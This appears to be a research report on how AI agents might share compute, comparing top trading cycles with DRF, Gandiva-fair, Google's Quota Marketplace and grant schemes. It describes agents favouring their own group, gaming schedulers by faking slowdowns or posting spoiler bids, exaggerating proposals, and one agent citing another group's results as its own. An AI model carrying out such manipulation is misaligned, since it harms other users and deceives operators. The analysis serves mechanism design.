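The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra had seemed impartial after real rounds, splitting the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, but it strongly favoured its own group once the record showed the group doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. A test of new agents could easily miss a concern for what others receive that develops after the agents have watched one another trade.

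Individual behaviour could override group loyalty. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group.

The decisions in which agents could give away their own points can reveal concerns that outweigh their own share, because an agent that put its own share first would keep all ten. Without a record, the agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. With a record from the real rounds, they kept at most 2.8 on all but two of the OpenAI models, so seeing others share also made them more generous. The favouritism score alone doesn't show that agents would give up points for others, since an agent that had already decided to give away six points could use a concern that only breaks ties to choose who got them. The points also had no use outside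 the experiment, so agents might be less generous with compute that they need for a task.

Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the record's effect on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed favouritism under every wording.

An operator may be able to prevent some of this favouritism by hiding identities. When Chen removed the group names and gave the recipients new names, favouritism fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. TTC would still work, because agents can rank slots without knowing who holds them. But teammates that can communicate outside the exchange could reveal their identities to one another.

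### Choosing whom to swap with

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a slot exchange. AI models answered the same problems that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In each problem, four pirates divided ten items. The model played one pirate and knew how much it valued each item. In one version, it also saw everyone's items and how much the other pirates valued their own items and the model's. It could keep its items or swap all of them with another pirate.

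Han and colleagues sorted the swaps into three types:

- A *selfish* swap benefits only the agent that chooses it.
- A *Pareto* swap leaves both agents at least as well off as before.
- A *selfless* swap benefits the other agent at the chooser's expense.

When a Pareto swap was available, every model chose one more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Most models never made a selfless swap, though a substantial share of people did. Phi-4-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made selfish swaps more often than people.

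This is encouraging for TTC, because an agent with own-share-first preferences would never make a selfless swap. The selfish swaps are also less worrying than they may seem, because TTC is individually rational and would not force the other pirate into a harmful swap if that pirate ranked its items honestly.

The absence of selfless swaps suggests that most models didn't care about the other pirates enough to accept a worse share for themselves. But the pirates were strangers, and the strongest concerns in the other experiments arose when agents had a shared history or team. The three categories also can't show whether the models considered the other pirates when breaking ties, since a completely selfish agent would choose a Pareto swap if it offered the best items. Researchers could test this by offering an agent two swaps that are equally good for it but leave its old items with different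 pirates.

Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that what the models considered depended on how the question was put. When asked whether to swap, the models mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless nobody else had a bundle they preferred. When asked whether their share was acceptable, they more often compared it with a fair share or with what others had. Under TTC, agents compare slots, which is closer to the question about swapping. If an operator also asked whether the final allocation was acceptable, the same agents might show much more concern about what others received.

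## How shared computing systems allocate in practice

Users of shared clusters were gaming the rules long before AI agents arrived. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, and users who discovered that one stage's quota was low ran that work in slots meant for the other. A search company promised dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, for instance 80% of the time, and some users ran pointless loops to reach the target.

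Dominant resource fairness, the Gandiva-fair scheduler and Google's Quota Marketplace all allocate shared hardware among users who may behave like this. None uses top trading cycles (TTC), which exchanges whole slots one for one. They mostly divide capacity into flexible amounts instead.

### Equal shares of what each user needs most

*Dominant resource fairness* (DRF) divides several resources at once. A user's dominant resource is the one it receives the largest share of, as a fraction of the cluster's total. DRF gives every user the same share of its own dominant resource, as far as supplies allow.

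Suppose a cluster has 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of user 2's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) gives user 1 enough for three tasks (3 CPUs and 12 GB) and user 2 enough for two (6 CPUs and 2 GB). User 1 then has two thirds of the memory, user 2 has two thirds of the CPUs, and no CPUs are left.

DRF is strategy-proof if users need resources in fixed proportions and care only about how many tasks they can run. For example, if user 1 claimed to need 2 CPUs per task, the CPUs would run out sooner, and each user would get only half the supply of its dominant resource. User 1 would have 9 GB of memory, enough for 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

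Trading at market prices, by contrast, lets a user gain by lying. Suppose each user in this example starts with half of everything. With honest reports, user 2 can run about 1.64 tasks after trading, but it can raise this to 1.8 by claiming that each task needs 2 GB instead of 1. TTC protects against lying because it allows only one-for-one exchanges of whole slots, so an operator can't assume that every kind of exchange between owners offers the same protection.

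Displacement concerns can cause a problem for dominant resource fairness (DRF) that they don't cause for top trading cycles (TTC). Suppose a cluster has 10 GPUs and 100 CPUs. Users 1 and 2 need one GPU and one CPU for each task, while user 3's tasks need only a CPU. DRF gives users 1 and 2 5 GPUs and 5 CPUs each, and user 3 gets the other 90 CPUs. If user 2 claims to need five CPUs per task, it still gets 5 GPUs but now takes 25 CPUs, leaving user 3 with 70. User 2 can run five tasks either way, so it can harm user 3 without losing anything.

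TTC prevents this because it is non-bossy. DRF also prevents it when every user needs some of every resource, because everyone then ends up with the same dominant share, and a user can't lower the others' shares without lowering its own.

*Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes DRF as the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, a widely used job queue for Kubernetes clusters. But DRF isn't designed for choosing between fast and slow GPUs, because most training jobs can run on either kind at different speeds, whereas a job that needs memory can't run without it.

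### Trading slow GPUs for fast ones

Gandiva-fair, a scheduler from Microsoft Research India, is closer to TTC because its users start with endowments and trade them. Users with equal entitlements start with equal shares of every GPU model. The scheduler measures how fast their jobs run on each model and looks for trades (Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues, 2020, *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning*).

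The table's example has 60 K80s, an older GPU model, and 12 newer V100s. Output is in K80 equivalents, so a V100 counts as 5 if the user's jobs run five times as fast on it as on a K80.

| User | Speedup on a V100 | K80s and V100s before | Output before | K80s and V100s after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 20 and 4 | 25 | 40 and 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 and 4 | 40 | 20 and 4 | 40 |
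| 3 | 6.25 | 20 and 4 | 45 | 0 and 8 | 50 |

User 3 gives user 1 five K80s for each V100. The exchange rate is 5 because that is the second-highest speedup. At a rate of 1.25, user 3 would receive the entire gain from the trade, and at 6.25, user 1 would.

TTC would miss this trade. Every user prefers a V100 to a K80, so nobody would swap a V100 for a single K80.

In a test with four users and 100 GPUs of three types, such trades sped up two users' work by about 30%. The other two users did at least as well as before.

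Chaudhary and colleagues set the exchange rate at the second-highest speedup to discourage users from inflating their own speedups by deliberately slowing their jobs on K80s. If user 2 appeared to have a speedup of 6.5, it would win the trade but give up 6.25 K80s for each V100, when a V100 is worth only 5 K80s to it.

This protection is incomplete. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) gives a counterexample in which three users with speedups of 2, 3 and 4 start with equal shares of one slow and one fast GPU. The user with a speedup of 4 first trades all its slow GPU time for fast GPU time from the user with a speedup of 2. The user with a speedup of 3 then trades with the same seller. Because only two users are left, the price is halfway between their speedups, at 2.5. If the seller claims a speedup of 2.8 instead of 2, the price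 rises to 2.9 and the seller keeps more of its fast GPU time. The seller's output rises by about 3%, and the buyer's falls by about 4%.

This lie would be harder to carry out in Gandiva-fair, because the scheduler measures speedups instead of relying on reported ones. To appear to have a speedup of 2.8, the seller would have to slow its jobs on the slow GPU by about 29%. The seller does most of its work on that GPU, so its output would fall from about 1.18 to 0.93. It could gain from slowing down only if it did so briefly while the scheduler was measuring, but Gandiva-fair keeps updating its measurements.

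Displacement concerns create another weakness. In the table, user 2 sets the price without trading, so it might change its behaviour to help one of the traders or hurt the other, as the losing bidder in a second-price auction might.

Mo and colleagues propose an alternative, OEF, with separate versions for competing and cooperating users. The version for competing users is strategy-proof, though their definition covers only users who overstate their speedups. The cooperative version lacks this protection but ensures that no user prefers another's allocation and that everyone does at least as well as they would with an equal share of every GPU type. On a 24-GPU cluster, OEF increased total training speed by up to 32% compared with earlier schedulers.

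### When neighbours slow each other down

Some displacement concerns come from sharing hardware, not from agents liking or disliking one another. Jobs on the same server can compete for memory bandwidth and for cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor, so a job may run more slowly beside one neighbour than beside another.

An operator can measure this *interference* instead of asking agents about it. The operator runs a job alone, then alongside each job likely to share its server, and compares the speeds. A scheduler like Gandiva-fair, which already times jobs as they run, could also record which other jobs were on the server.

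Suppose a job on a fast GPU processes 100 batches of data a minute when it runs alone, 92 beside B's job and 78 beside C's. On a slower GPU in a separate server, it processes 85. Its owner should prefer the fast GPU if B will be the neighbour and the slow one if C will be, so no single ranking is right in both cases. In terms of the gap test, the two GPUs differ by 15 batches a minute, while a neighbour can slow the job by up to 22. If the worst neighbour slowed the job by only 10 batches a minute, the fast GPU would always be better, and the owner could rank it first without knowing who the neighbour would be.

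An operator can measure how much a job slows down, but not how much that matters to the job's owner. A job with a distant deadline may lose 22% of its speed without real harm. Agents can also distort the measurements. An agent that wanted to keep a rival away could slow its own job whenever the two shared a server, although it would lose some output.

Preventing interference may be simpler than including it in the exchange. An operator could make each slot a whole server, or divide the cache and memory bandwidth as well. *Managing Shared Resources in the Datacenter Era* (Zahedi, 2022) describes a rule that divides both so that no user prefers another's share and everyone does at least as well as with an equal split. The rule reduces total throughput by less than 10% compared with one that ignores fairness. Time windows on a single machine also avoid interference if only one agent's job runs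 at a time.

### Google's market for training chips

Google uses a market to allocate several hundred thousand AI chips among its teams. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how this market replaced fixed quotas that administrators usually revised every three or six months. The company now gives each business unit buying power, and the unit's administrators give credits to teams. Software bids on the teams' behalf, and the market sets new prices about once a minute.

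For each type of chip, the price rises until demand matches supply. Suppose 80 chips are available and three teams bid for them:

| Team | Credits bid | Chips wanted | Chips received at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

At a price of 2, team 2 can afford more chips than it wants, while the other teams spend their whole bids.

The market partly protects endowments. If a unit owns chips, its teams pay only for the chips it gets from the shared supply. A unit that owns 60 chips and buys 40 more at 2 credits each spends 80 credits, so its teams pay an average of 0.8 credits per chip across all 100. The unit benefits from its endowment without having to find a trading partner.

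Sivan and colleagues found that jobs occupied 93% of the chips in a market and 75% of those in a similarly large pool with fixed quotas. The comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, so other differences between the pools may explain part of the gap. But when both pools received new chips, teams in the market quickly moved to them because they were cheap, while many of the new chips in the other pool stayed idle for longer.

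TTC would be hard to run in this setting. The amount of capacity each team wants changes from hour to hour, and the company can add chips or take them back at short notice. An exchange based on last week's endowments would soon be out of date.

TTC could still help with simpler conflicts over timing. In one of Sivan and colleagues' examples, two teams have equal shares of the chips in two periods, but one team needs them mainly in the first period and the other mainly in the second. Trading would nearly double the value that each team gets. Because the teams rank the periods in opposite orders, one-for-one swaps are enough, so TTC can find this trade, unlike the one between K80s and V100s.

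Quota Marketplace offers weaker protection against lying than TTC does. Sivan and colleagues prove that the market is Pareto efficient if no team is large enough to affect prices and every team spends its credits well. The proof doesn't show that honesty is the best strategy for a team that can affect prices.

A team could even raise its rivals' costs for free by submitting a job that needs every chip of one type in one location and is therefore unlikely to start. The bid would push up prices for everyone else, but the team would pay only if the job ran. In case the job did start, the team could program it to fail immediately. Google's policies forbid employees from disrupting others on purpose. An operator whose AI agents work for competing users might not be able to rely on such a rule.

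Google could charge teams for the chips they are allocated instead of those they use, but teams would then pay even when a scheduling conflict kept their jobs from running. VCG payments are another option, but Sivan and colleagues worry that users would find them harder to understand than a single price per chip.

### Limits on how much agents can harm one another

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, propose a different mechanism for agents that may try to harm others. It tracks how much each agent's requests reduce every other agent's access, without using money or reports of displacement concerns.

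In one model, a server runs one job at a time. Each agent receives a new job in every period, and jobs that don't run may wait or expire. Agents report how many high-value jobs they have waiting, and the mechanism chooses at random among agents that report at least one. With ten agents, a job is high-value if it is in the top tenth of the jobs its agent typically receives.

After each report, the mechanism simulates one future with the actual report and another with a typical report from an agent that follows the rules. The difference is how many high-value jobs another agent can expect to lose or gain because of the report. If one agent's reports have caused any other agent too large a total expected loss, the reporting agent must report zero for a while.

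An agent that reports honestly is then guaranteed a minimum level of access, even if all the others work together to harm it. Lin and colleagues compare this guarantee with an ideal in which each of the ten agents runs the best tenth of its jobs. If jobs expire immediately, the guarantee is about 65% of the ideal, because in 35% of periods nobody has a high-value job to run. The longer jobs can wait, the closer the guarantee gets to 100%. These figures leave out a loss that, averaged per period, becomes negligible over time. No planner could guarantee every agent a larger fraction in all cases.

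TTC protects only what an agent already owns, whereas Lin and colleagues' mechanism gives agents a reasonable amount of access over time even if they own nothing. However, their theorem establishes only how well an honest agent will do, not that honesty is always its best policy.

Another way to share capacity over time is to give users tokens to spend on access. Zahedi describes a strategy-proof token rule that guarantees users at least half of what they would get by using only their own resources. In simulations based on data from Google clusters, users received at least 98% of that amount. TTC guarantees the full value of an agent's slot, but only in a one-off exchange where each agent has a single slot to trade.

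### Auctions and grants for AI agents

Some companies want to sell GPU time through public auctions that AI agents could eventually join. In 2025, Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reported that OneChronos, which runs a trading system for US shares, had joined the auction-design firm Auctionomics to build such a market. The two companies named no participants. Another company, Compute Exchange, said it had already held a GPU auction that year. In late September, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) reported that OneChronos and Auctionomics were hinting at an imminent launch.

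Salmon describes bids that would contain far more information than a TTC ranking. A buyer might ask for an uninterrupted block of time but accept breaks if another buyer needed the machines urgently. A buyer might also prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but be willing to use a larger number of older H100s for more hours at a slightly lower price. Such bids would suit training runs that need a flexible mix of resources, but they wouldn't solve the problems that arise when bidders care who wins if they lose.

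Research agents may compete for compute the way scientists compete for funding. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose a system in which a human administrator announces a call for proposals with a topic and a budget. Lead agents can submit a proposal or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The top-ranked proposals receive credit to spend on compute, and any unspent credit returns to a common pool.

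Asaria and colleagues have run this system with about 10,000 agents, including a few hundred lead agents. The lead agents submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received grants. The administrator asked them to improve the early training of language models but didn't suggest a method. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute by building a larger model from a smaller trained one. Other groups tested the underlying claim and came to different conclusions.

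These results don't show that grants allocate compute better than other methods, since Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared them using the same amount of compute. The system also doesn't guarantee that honest proposals do best, so an agent might win a grant by exaggerating what its project will achieve. Agents can also write proposals with very little effort, and one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred.

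The judges' displacement concerns could matter as much as the applicants', because the judges decide who gets compute. Applicants and judges can't exchange messages, which makes collusion harder. But agents learned about one another through shared hardware. In one project, an agent looked at the list of running jobs, mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. An operator who hides identities in a TTC exchange would also have to hide job lists, or agents might work out who holds which slot.

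TTC requires agents to already have compute, so it could be used after a grant program has decided which projects deserve it. If the winners received fixed time windows, they could use TTC to trade windows when their schedules changed.

### How TTC fared in New Orleans

In 2012, New Orleans began using a version of TTC to assign places at many of its public schools, but it switched to deferred acceptance after one year. Officials had found TTC hard to explain to families, and TTC could give a place to a student with a lower priority than another student the school had rejected.

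Suppose two schools, X and Y, have one place each. School X ranks student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 third. School Y ranks student 3 first. Student 1 wants Y, while students 2 and 3 both want X. Under TTC, students 1 and 3 trade their claims and get their first choices. Student 2 gets neither place, even though X ranks student 2 above student 3.

Deferred acceptance would give X to student 1 and Y to student 3. Student 2 would still get neither place, and the other two would be worse off than under TTC. But the district could tell student 2's family that X admitted someone with a higher priority. Under TTC, it would have to explain that student 3 got into X by trading a claim to another school.

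An operator could face the same complaint if it used TTC with priorities based on task urgency. An agent with an urgent task might lose a GPU to an agent that has a less urgent task but a useful claim to trade. The outcome is easier to defend when agents own their slots. If A swaps its reserved slot with B, C may be disappointed, but C never had a claim to A's slot.
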